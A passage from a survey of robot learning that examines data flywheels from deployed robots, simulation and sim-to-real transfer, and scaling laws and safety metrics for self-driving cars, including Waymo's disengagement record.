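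These robots had some information about force. If a finger stops before reaching the position that the policy commanded, something is probably blocking it, which shows up in the joint readings. Human video contains no such signal, but a few hours of robot data can supply it. Brooks's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that robots can learn no dexterous tasks from this kind of data, though it could still be right about human-level dexterity. None of these results compares the same robot with and without touch, and Johansson's subject could still light a match, but much more slowly.

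A direct test would train two versions of a model on the same hours of data, one with touch and one without, and compare them on tasks where the contact is hidden from the camera. This kind of data is beginning to appear. *Ego2Real* (2026), for example, trains two-handed robots on first-person human demonstrations that record touch as well as video.

### When working robots improve themselves

Goldberg proposes closing the data gap by putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Developers would combine learned models with established engineering methods, such as explicit motion planning, to make a robot reliable enough for one job. The working robots would then collect data that improves them and helps them learn related jobs. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel and gives as examples Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's machines, which moved from sorting packages to stacking them.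 Goldberg has a stake in this approach as a co-founder of Ambi, but the argument deserves attention because a large fleet could collect data so quickly. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record about 6,700 years of data a year, enough to fill the 100,000-year gap in 15 years.

But most of those hours would be similar. Goldberg notes that industry already has thousands of robots running around the clock, but many only weld or paint the same parts. Customers also tend to buy robots for jobs that robots already do well, so a fleet collects the least data on the tasks it still needs to learn.

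Failures are more informative, and a large fleet records many of them. Ambi's figures imply a rate of about 520 packages an hour, and its machines drop a package a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, they would have recorded nearly 600,000 drops in 22 years of operation, far more than any laboratory could collect by running a few hundred attempts at a time.

As with the practice attempts of π*0.6, however, failures become rarer as the robots improve. Suppose that the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of hours recorded, H:

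failures per hour ∝ H^(−α)

For α below 1, adding up the failures over all the hours gives

total failures recorded ∝ H^(1 − α)

If α is 0.3, ten times the hours contain only about five times as many failures. The useful part of the data keeps growing, but more slowly than fleet hours. New customers bring unfamiliar packages and buildings that make the robots fail in new ways, so a company that doubles its fleet by entering new kinds of warehouse should learn more than one that adds the same number of machines to its existing sites.

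Developers also have to decide how to use the recordings. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model partly on robots' own attempts, including failures. The company warns that simply adding such data gives poor results, because the model averages together good and bad ways of doing a task. Developers can avoid this by labelling the quality of each attempt, or by using the data to train a model to predict the effects of actions. A recording of a dropped cup, for example, shows what happens when a gripper opens too early, even though a policy shouldn't imitate it. *LDA-1B* (2026), a model that learns both to predict the effects of actions and to choose them, improved by 10% when its training included low-quality recordings that developers usually discard. The humanoid maker 1X likewise reports that its world model improved with recordings of robots acting on their own.

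### What the scaling laws omit after deployment

The scaling laws in the preceding sections relate performance to the data, model size or computing power used before deployment, so none of them describes a flywheel. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that these laws leave out robots that carry what they learn from one job into the next. For such a robot, the amount of teaching each new task requires matters as much as the error rate. The work needed to update the robot matters too. If a conventional policy fails with one unfamiliar container, its developer may have to collect new data, retrain the whole network, and check that the policy can still do everything it could before.

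Nie and colleagues propose two formulas for learning after deployment:

future error = E + A × X^(−α)

teaching needed for a new task = D + B × X^(−β)

E and D are floors, and A, B, α and β are constants. X is the robot's "effective reusable experience", the sum of the scores between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to each past experience. Each score depends on how reliable the experience is, how much it adds to what the robot has already covered, and whether the robot can find it and apply it in a new scene. Ten thousand nearly identical recordings could therefore raise X by less than one new experience that makes many tasks possible.

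This hypothesis describes the missing quantity better than fleet hours do, but Nie and colleagues have not fitted either formula to data. They have built a system to which the formulas could apply. It stores skills as separate "blocks", such as picking up or releasing a container, and a general language model chooses and combines them. Adding a skill leaves the language model and the existing blocks unchanged. In a small simulated test on two related tasks, the system succeeded in none of six attempts with a library of six blocks, and in four after two more blocks were added.

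Two library sizes and twelve attempts are too few to establish a curve. A proper test would score X before each new task, fit the formulas to the robot's early results, and check whether they predict the later ones. It would also count the work of maintaining the library. Nie and colleagues expect total work to grow roughly in proportion to the number of skills if developers can check each new block on its own. If they have to check it against every existing block, a library of 1,000 skills would require about 500,000 checks.

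## Simulation: turning computing power into robot experience

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move. If skills practised in a simulator also work on a physical robot, a developer can buy computing power instead of paying operators. Robot experience can then grow as fast as computing power does.

Simulation can generate robot experience much faster than real time. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated about 650 hours of a humanoid walking up to a bowl and picking it up, in roughly 150,000 simulated scenes. This took one graphics processor (GPU) about 40 hours, so each hour of computing produced about 16 hours of experience. At that rate, four GPUs could match the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI was collecting in November 2025, and 10,000 GPUs could fill Goldberg's 100,000-year gap in about seven months, although all of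 that experience would be of the same bowl-fetching task.

### How a robot learns in simulation

The developer starts by modelling the robot's body, including its joints, motors and the mass of each part, and the scene around it. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes a simulator as a function:

next state = f_sim(current state, action, e)

Here e stands for settings such as mass and friction. The real world follows a different function, f_real. The mismatch between the simulator's function and f_real causes the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical machine.

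The developer then runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. In each copy, the policy tries actions and receives a reward, a number that is high when the robot does what the developer wants, such as walking at the right speed without falling. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards, and the copies try again.

The developer varies the physics from copy to copy. One robot may be heavier, another may walk on a slippery floor, and the program may push any of them at random. A policy that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real world. Jim Fan of Nvidia, quoted in the blog post *Fifty Failures a Day*, describes the real world as one more copy after ten thousand simulated ones.

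A simulator also has information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact friction of the ground. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), developers use this information to train a "teacher" policy, then train a "student" to imitate the teacher using only readings from the robot's own sensors. The student can then run on the physical robot, often without further training.

### Why walking transfers well

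Robots fall a lot while they learn to walk, but in a simulator the falls are harmless. With *STRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a single robot's worth of experience, the robot still fell an average of 440 times in each 83-minute run, and over 2,000 times without the method's two main components.

Training can also take only minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids on one consumer GPU, using thousands of parallel simulations with rough ground and random pushes. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) cut the training time for one of these humanoids, the Unitree G1, to 0.77 minutes on four data-centre GPUs. On one such GPU, its method took 2.5 minutes, compared with about 9.5 for the 2025 method. These times exclude start-up, which can take up to three minutes, and Bohlinger and Peters have tested their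 policies only in simulation.

Other robots have learned to walk in simulation and then walked in the real world. The humanoid maker Figure said that it simulated years of practice in a few hours and that its robot then walked without any adjustments (Lee 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*).

Rayyan and colleagues say walking suits simulation because contact is usually limited to the robot's feet on the floor, and because the policy needs a few readings from the body instead of camera images. Faster training helps robots learn to walk, but it does not make a simulator better at predicting what happens when a robot picks something up.

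### Why handling objects is harder

A gripper depends on friction with objects of many shapes and materials. Whether a nut catches on a thread depends on tiny gaps and how the surfaces slide, and simulators only approximate both. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* that soft objects and liquids remain difficult to simulate accurately. Touch is even harder to simulate, because the simulator has to calculate how a soft fingertip deforms as well as where it is.

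More computing power solves only part of this problem. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) trained robots to handle cable-like objects and got more reliable policies with 1,024 parallel copies of the simulation on a GPU than with four on an ordinary processor. Running more copies speeds up practice, but it doesn't make the simulated cable behave more like a real one.

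Another obstacle is that a robot moving at random almost never threads a nut, so it almost never earns a reward to learn from. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the main reason robots have gained less than language models from simply scaling up reinforcement learning. Its remedy is to start the simulated copies in many different situations, including some where the task is nearly finished.

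*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) tested this approach with up to about a million (2^20) parallel copies. One task was to thread a nut onto a bolt, which took about six and a half turns. With starting situations chosen at random, a million copies reached only a 6% success rate, because many of these situations were ones the policy had already mastered or could not yet solve. Favouring situations in which the policy succeeded about half the time raised the success rate to 70%, and performance improved with every increase in the number of copies.

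They also trained camera-based policies for three assembly tasks and ran them on a physical arm without further training.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto bolt | 89% | 37.5% (18 of 48) |
| Rod into hole | 93% | 61% (30 of 49) |
| Gear onto shaft | 96% | 94% (47 of 50) |

The three policies perform almost equally well in simulation, but on the physical arm one fails in 6% of attempts and another in more than 60%. This gap also limits the use of simulators for testing. A developer can easily simulate the 3,000 trials without a failure needed to show 99.9% reliability, but those trials would show only that the simulated robot is reliable.

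Simulated tests may still help a developer choose between policies. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five kinds of policy entirely on simulated data and found that they ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real arm. But the best one succeeded in only 25% of the real attempts, and each task had just ten trials.

Robots have been learning to handle objects in simulation for years. The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019. *A Balanced Data Diet* notes that such successes commonly relied on rewards, practice schedules or demonstrations designed for each task. The paper's own assembly policies all learned from one simple reward, given mainly for finishing the task. Computing power has therefore replaced some of this task-specific engineering, although the nut-and-bolt result shows that the physics is still a problem.

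### What simulated data adds to real data

Developers can reduce their dependence on the simulator's accuracy by training a policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, called co-training. Maddukuri and colleagues tried this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and thousands of simulated ones. Average success on the real robots rose from 45% to 83%. Success at closing a cabinet door rose from 10% to 100%, but even excluding that task, the average still rose from 52% to 80%.

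*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines when more simulated data stops helping a robot learn to push a T-shaped block to a target position. When the robot had 10 real demonstrations, the best mixture with up to 2,000 simulated ones raised its real-world successes from 2 to 14 out of 20 attempts. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised them from 10 to 19. With 150, the robot succeeded every time without simulated data.

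For larger experiments, the team replaced the physical robot with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting. As the number of simulated demonstrations grew to 4,000, success levelled off, and only more demonstrations from the target environment raised the limit. The prediction error followed a more regular curve:

action error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587)

S is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations, and R is the number from the environment that stood in for reality. Under this formula, doubling R reduces the error about as much as quadrupling S. The error seemed to flatten slightly at the largest values of S.

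Wei and colleagues suggest that a policy relies mostly on demonstrations from the environment it is running in, and uses simulated ones for situations those demonstrations don't cover. Once the simulated data has filled these gaps, more of it adds little.

Accurate physics mattered more than perfect images. Matching the two environments' physics exactly improved the policy by 15.5%, while matching only their appearance made it slightly worse, apparently because the policy could no longer use appearance to determine which physics applied.

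The proportions of the mixture matter too. When Maddukuri and colleagues trained a humanoid to move a cup, it succeeded most often, 95% of the time, when 99% of its training examples came from simulation. Raising that share further cut success to as low as 60%. But adding real data does not always help. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid did worse on one task when trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations than when trained on 800 simulated ones alone. The researchers suspect that the remaining visual differences between simulation and reality limited the benefit of mixing.

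### Practice after imitation

Rayyan and colleagues found a limit to learning from simulated demonstrations alone. In simulation, their humanoid fetched the bowl in 40% of attempts after training on 5,000 demonstrations and 67% after 50,000, but training on 150,000 brought no further gain. The demonstrations came from a program that had the bowl's exact position and moved through fixed phases, such as reaching, descending and closing the gripper. The policy received only camera images and the robot's own state, so it could not predict exactly when the program would change phase.

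Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in simulation from 67% to 83%. The team started eight simulated copies in exactly the same situation, compared the results, and reinforced the actions of those that succeeded. A physical room can't be reset that precisely. Success on the real robot rose from 57% to 73%, but each policy had only 30 attempts, so the difference could be partly chance.

Even with practice, demonstrations were still necessary. When the team applied the same method to the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, its success rate never rose above 42%. A weak policy produces many groups in which every copy fails, and these groups provide no comparison to learn from.

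Corrections can also improve a policy that has plateaued. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, an AI agent collected new demonstrations in situations where the policy had failed. Adding them to the training data improved performance after ordinary demonstrations had stopped helping.

### Practising inside a learned world model

A policy can also practise inside a world model instead of a physics simulator, which is how Bohlinger and Peters trained a humanoid so quickly. Their world model is a neural network that learns from a simulator how the robot moves, then predicts its movements about 65 times faster than the simulator can compute them. The training program can also work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the reward, instead of estimating this from random attempts. The method needed an eighth as many simulator steps as the 2025 method.

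A policy trained in a world model can fail in situations the world model has not learned about. In one version of the experiment, all the simulated robots added random variations to their movements to explore. After about 45 minutes of training, the policy sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of tests run without these variations. Letting half the robots move without the variations solved the problem.

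Because this world model learned from a simulator, it also learned the simulator's mistakes. A model trained on real video might avoid some of them. Maddukuri and colleagues suggest using world models to produce training data for soft objects and liquids, but Dong and colleagues found that models trained on video still predict handled objects poorly.

### Vedder's forecast and the work of building scenes

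In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robotics will develop as language models did. Language models were first trained to imitate huge amounts of internet text, then better-chosen examples, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder thinks the last step was necessary because imitation rewards a confident guess, which often looks more like the right answer than "I don't know" does. Reinforcement learning scores the final result, so a model has to detect its mistakes and recover from them.

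Vedder thinks robotics is still in the imitation stages and has a similar problem with reliability. People cannot keep correcting a robot on every new task, so it will have to practise by itself. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that it will do this in traditional physics simulators modelled on real scenes.

The FetchMan results support this sequence, since imitation reached a limit and practice in simulation raised it. The comparison with language models is weaker for the practice stage, because a language model learning to write programs can run them on a real computer during training, while a robot in a simulator practises on an approximation of its job.

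The strongest objection is that building accurate scenes also requires data from the physical world, because somebody has to obtain the shapes, weights and friction of the objects in each new task. The research institute Ai2 limited its simulator, *ToyBlocks*, to an arm and some blocks on a table. It considered it infeasible to combine realistic physics, automatic task generation and broad coverage in an open-ended setting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the whole approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

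*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against this objection, because it automated much of the work of building simulations. To simulate mugs, for instance, an AI agent studies internet pictures and writes a program that generates many different mugs. Other agents check that these cover the variety of real mugs and that their shapes are physically plausible. The system then adapts a single human demonstration, recorded in simulation, to all the new objects.

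The team tested this on hanging up a mug, placing a pot on a cooktop and putting a charger in a drawer. With 10 sets of simulated objects and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the average score on a physical robot was 57.6%. With 160 sets and 16,000 demonstrations, it was above 96% on all three tasks, without any real-world training data. Because objects and demonstrations increased together, the result does not show how much each contributed. *MolmoB0T* (2026) found that more demonstrations improved a robot's picking but more simulated environments made little difference, so developers also have to find out which kinds of variety help.

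SimScale's comparisons also show how much the quality of scenes and demonstrations matters. Policies trained on its objects performed 41.5% better on average than policies trained on objects that GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, designed directly. GPT-6 Astra also wrote programs that completed the tasks in more than 95% of simulated attempts, but policies trained on these demonstrations almost always failed on the real robot. The programs made the arm pause unnaturally and often moved it in ways that left the object out of the wrist camera's view.

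Developers can therefore use computing power for much of the scene building when the main difficulty is the variety of shapes. Pictures of mugs contain much less information about their weight or slipperiness than about their shape, and the three tasks did not involve cloth, food or liquids. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) promises to turn one physical task into many simulated ones, but the company's method still starts from real robots, places and interactions. A developer who wants a robot to handle a new kind of fabric will probably have to measure how the fabric behaves before simulation can provide useful practice, however many GPUs are available.

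## Scaling laws for predicting and planning in traffic

Driving is the physical task where scaling is most likely to work as it has for language models. Cars differ from one another much less than robots do, and a driver operates only steering, throttle and brakes, so one network can learn from a whole fleet. A car also rarely has to touch anything. Most importantly, people drive anyway, and a car with sensors can record every trip as a demonstration. The dataset used in Waymo's scaling study contains 447,000 hours of driving, more than 20 times as much as LingBot-VLA's teleoperated recordings.

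### Turning traffic into tokens

A self-driving car has to predict where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it will go in the next few seconds, and choose its own path. The two jobs depend on each other, because the driver in the next lane may merge only if the car slows down.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained one kind of network for both jobs at Waymo. Its first half, the encoder, reads five seconds of history. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. The second half, the decoder, predicts the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds, one step at a time. Each step is a motion token, chosen from a fixed list of small changes in movement:

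next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + a

Here a is the value of the token. The term in brackets repeats the last movement, so a = 0 means keeping the same speed and direction, and other values mean accelerating, braking or turning. With 22 steps for each of eight road users, a prediction has 176 tokens. Training works as it does for a language model, with recorded movements of road users in place of text. The decoder uses every road user's earlier movements, so it can learn that one driver's braking makes the next one brake.

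### What Waymo measured

Waymo used only recordings of human safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping training examples. The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets, and found the best model size for each budget. The lowest loss followed a power law in the computing power, C, with a floor. The best split between model size and data was

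best model size ∝ C^0.63 and best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the recommended model is therefore 4.3 times larger and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. In the finding that model size should grow "1.5x as fast" as data, 1.5 is the ratio of the two exponents.

The best model size grows quickly but starts small. With the same training compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that most recordings show routine driving, so a model needs many of them to learn the less common manoeuvres, and that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. Small models suit a car because it has to react quickly.

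A power law with a floor fitted the results much better than a pure power law, but the floor's meaning is unclear. Predictions may be close to the limit of how predictable traffic is. The floor could also come from the overlap between examples, from training on them repeatedly, or from the sparse description of each scene. The budgets covered only a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with seven for some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues measured.

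Waymo then tested whether models with a lower loss drive better. It briefly trained each model further to follow a route, then had it drive through 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and followed one that was typical of the group and made reasonable progress. Some of the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings, while others reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along the same kind of curve as the loss.

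This is the best evidence that prediction error can indicate how well a model drives in closed loop. Earlier studies that found a weak link had mostly compared different kinds of model, whereas Waymo changed only the scale of one design. But the failure count includes driving that was too slow or too bold as well as collisions, so the published curve does not show how fast collisions fell with scale.

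Waymo's public account, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, draws a stronger conclusion than the technical report. It presents the result as the first sign that more data and computing power can improve real-world performance, and says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that scaling helps. The technical report contains no road test, and Baniodeh and colleagues write that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

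### Other drivers' paths and extra samples

Waymo's cars also record the paths of the vehicles around them, which can serve as demonstrations for training. The team trained models only on other road users' paths, then tested them on the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles driven by Waymo's own staff. Since a car in traffic usually has several others in view, this could multiply the supply of data. However, this ratio may overstate the value of observed driving, because all the observed vehicles were near a Waymo car, on the same roads and in the same conditions.

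A developer can also use more computing power in the car instead of in training. A small model can generate more possible futures, which a program then groups into a few distinct ones. Waymo varied the number of futures from 8 to 1,024 and found that generating more made small models competitive with larger ones, up to a point. Beyond that point, generating a few futures with a larger model gave better predictions for the same amount of computation.

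### How much data a further gain would take

In *DriveGPT* (2024), Huang, Wolff and colleagues at the robotaxi company Cruise scaled a similar model further, to 1.4 billion parameters and 120 million recorded segments. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.102. They estimated that cutting the best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, and by 20%, 1.4 billion.

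Adding parameters helped much less. On the full dataset, the loss stopped improving at about 94 million parameters, and larger models eventually overfitted. On 21 million examples, model size made almost no difference. Like Waymo's result, this suggests that a company with a fixed set of recordings gains little from a billion-parameter model of this type. The model Cruise ran on a real car had 8 million parameters and responded in under 50 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues describe it handling dense traffic but give no failure rate.

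DriveGPT also provides evidence that average error can understate progress on safety. When the training data grew from 21 million to 120 million segments, average prediction error fell by 13%, while the share of predicted paths that overlapped another road user fell by 27% and the share that left the road fell by 39%. However, all these results are open-loop.

Both companies gave their models a list of objects. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead studied an end-to-end system at Nvidia that converts a camera image directly into a path for the next three seconds. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far the end of the predicted path was from the car's real position. They estimated that improving on the full dataset's result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% 29,000, and by 5% 273,000.

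The requirement rises so steeply because the fitted curve has a floor. In the published formula, only about 6.6% of the remaining error is above that floor, so no amount of data could reduce the error by 7%. But this floor applies to one small network. When the team roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the new model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the old one's error at 8,192 hours.

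The rate of improvement also depended on the manoeuvre. To test the forecasts, Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to the results for up to 2,048 hours and used them to calculate how much data would be needed to reach the errors they had measured at 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Exponent above the floor (all data) | Predicted hours (actual: 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 91.8% | 0.41 | 4,931 |
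| Changing lane | 3% | 0.35 | 10,000 |
| Turning | 5.2% | a different formula fitted better | 2,789 |
| All | 100% | 0.40 | 4,793 |

Someone planning data collection from the overall curve would have collected a little over half the data required, and someone using the curve for turning would have collected only a third. The extrapolation was only four times the measured range.

Work from 2026 has not settled how long such curves continue. *DriveWAM* (2026), which adapts a video-generating model to driving, improved steadily as its training set grew from 4,000 to 100,000 clips and showed no sign of saturation. *STELLAR* (2026) scaled models that detect objects around the car and did not find the strong regularity reported for language models. It attributes this to repetition in driving recordings, even across different trips, and to errors in the automatically generated labels.

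### When lower error stops improving driving

Nvidia's team also ran its models in a simulator, on two highway scenes with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the road rose with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about a kilometre, although open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Altering the training images to reduce the visual mismatch with the simulator did not help, nor did using a larger planning network.

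Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar split with 30,000 hours of data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188. In simulation, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, out of a maximum of 4 million.

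These results do not directly contradict Waymo's. Waymo enlarged the model along with the data, and its planner received the same kind of object list in simulation as in training, whereas Nvidia's and Li Auto's systems had to interpret artificial images. But a mismatch between artificial and real images cannot fully explain the difference. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained by imitation also used object lists, yet its performance levelled off after about 20,000 short scenes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with at most 10,000 scenes, collided and left the road much less often.

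Jeon and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recover a network's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal activity. More data made the networks better at ignoring distant cars, but in near-collisions they still registered the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected these internal predictions, the planned paths became safer. An imitation-trained policy can apparently score well by learning behaviors that suit ordinary traffic, such as following the car ahead, without learning to anticipate danger.

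### Average error and rare events

A smooth curve for average error contains little information about rare events, because they contribute so little to the average. Suppose a model's predicted paths are off by one metre in ordinary driving and by ten metres in a dangerous situation that makes up one in 100,000 examples. Eliminating the dangerous error would lower the average by only 0.01%, less than a slight improvement in lane keeping would. The average could therefore keep following the fitted curve while the model repeated the same fatal mistake.

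*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that scaling alone is far too slow for safety. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.1, reducing it from 10^−2 to 10^−6 takes 10^40 times as much data. The paper gives a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road as an example of a rare hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua lead Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

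That figure depends on treating prediction loss as a failure rate, but most deviations from a human driver's path are harmless. The exponent is also debatable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute values below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured exponents about three times as large. Still, Li Auto's exponent of 0.188 would imply about 10^21 times as much data, which is also infeasible.

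*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* calculates how much data a network needs to learn a rare event. An event with probability p appears about p × T times in a training run of T examples, and each time it pushes the network in the right direction. Ordinary scenes with several acceptable responses push the network about at random, and this noise grows in proportion to √T. The signal therefore exceeds the noise only when T is at least proportional to 1/p², so an event ten times rarer takes 100 times as much data to learn. The proof covers a very simple network and assumes that the developer doesn't make the event more common in the training data than it is on the road.

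Zheng and colleagues doubled the number of examples of two difficult manoeuvres while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million examples, and the error on those manoeuvres fell by 10% to 17%. Quadrupling the number of examples cut the error by 23% to 33%. By the study's overall power law, cutting average error by 23% would take a dataset four times as large, whereas these gains needed only hundreds or thousands of extra recordings. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns ordinary videos into training scenes, likewise found that added data helped most when it resembled the rare situations in question.

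Average error can also rank planners wrongly, because a metre towards an oncoming car counts the same as a metre towards an empty lane. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners in 151 unusual scenes. Reviewers judged whether each planned path added a danger that the expert driver's path had avoided. The planner with the lowest average error, 2.44 metres, added a danger in 65% of scenes, while the planner with the highest, 2.62 metres, did so in 51%. Average error still has some value, since these two averages are close and, for any one planner, larger errors did tend to be more dangerous.

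### What closed-loop simulation adds

Simulation can make rare events common and include the consequences of the car's own mistakes. *World Engine* (2026) tested both advantages. Increasing the training data from 12,000 to 103,000 recorded scenes improved ordinary driving predictably, but the gains in rare, dangerous scenes soon shrank. The study then took a model trained on half the data, found recordings in which its planned path would have caused a crash or left the road, and rebuilt them as interactive simulations with many variations in traffic. It used 288 dangerous scenes that the model had not been trained on to compare several kinds of post-training.

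| Post-training data | Open-loop score | Scenes completed safely in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% |
| Ordinary recordings | 49.4 | 69.6% |
| Rare recordings | 59.2 | 73.4% |
| Interactive simulations of rare scenes | 59.8 | 88.9% |

The last two models have almost the same open-loop score, but one fails more than twice as often as the other. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that matching the improvement with ordinary recordings would take 10 to 14 times as much data. The comparison favours their method because the simulator used to test the model was also used to train it.

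Other experiments confirm that scores on the two kinds of evaluation can move in opposite directions. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), open-loop post-training raised one model's rate of simulated collisions with pedestrians from 36% to 75%, while closed-loop post-training reduced it to 12%. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning made the model's predicted paths three to five centimetres less accurate on one dataset but halved how often the car left the road in simulation.

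Some popular tests are only partly closed-loop. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* points out that the NAVSIM benchmark simulates the car following a single planned path without replanning, and that the other vehicles do not react. Errors therefore cannot compound. Even in fully interactive tests, simulated drivers may give way too readily, so a planner can avoid a collision even when it pushes in where it should yield. Scores can also stop being informative. *DriveZero* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a planner that outscored replayed human driving in all six versions of a standard test, but the test checks only certain kinds of mistake, so this does not establish that the planner drives more safely than people.

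World Engine can rebuild only dangers that appear in the recordings. Its images get worse when the car strays far from the original path, and its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its cars. Developers cannot calculate a failure rate per kilometre from a test set of difficult scenes unless they know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

The method was also applied to a Huawei driving system trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. Collisions in simulation fell by 45.5% when other cars cut in, by 15.8% with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes, and by 13.2% with moving road users in ordinary driving. On the road in Shanghai, the improved system drove about 200 kilometres without a human taking over, while the original needed one intervention. A difference of one intervention could easily be chance, since by the 3/n rule, 200 kilometres without one is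 compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

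## Whether self-driving cars improve predictably with time and miles

Self-driving cars have a longer public record than any other learning robot. California has collected reports on their test drives since 2014. By June 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. This record shows how far the cars go before a person takes over, how often they crash, and how much they drive. Of these, only the amount of driving has grown at roughly the pace of a scaling curve.

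### Miles between disengagements

A disengagement happens when a human takes over from a self-driving system or the system hands back control. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report their disengagements and mileage each year. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, although the companies doubted its value.

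| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Until 2020, miles per disengagement seemed to follow a growth curve. The disengagement rates for 2016 and 2019 in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) were the lowest of any company, and Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its rate in a year. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported the 2020 peak in miles per disengagement. Extending the growth from 2016 to 2020 for another five years would have predicted about 270,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, 14 times the actual figure. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* reported 174 disengagements in 3.35 million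 miles that year, or one every 19,234 miles.

The drop in 2021 was too large to be chance, since Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 a year later. Waymo attributed the extra disengagements to a new vehicle, so the drop does not mean that the software got worse. A company can also report a worse figure while its cars are improving if it moves its test cars to harder streets as soon as they master easy ones.

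Reporting practices also distort the series. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that California defines "disengagement" more narrowly than the word suggests, counting only certain safety-relevant takeovers. According to The Robot Report, some companies report takeovers in which the car would have coped by itself, and others do not. A company can also change the threshold at which its software hands back control. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" even while the numbers were improving.

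The most important distortion is that the reports cover only testing, so they exclude Waymo's driving on certain streets once the company trusts its cars to run a commercial service there. Cities of the Future's *Waymo Zoox AV Testing* puts Waymo's reported miles at 4.8 million in 2023 and 2.9 million in 2024, though its commercial service grew rapidly over that period. The miles still reported probably come from driving that still needs a person on board.

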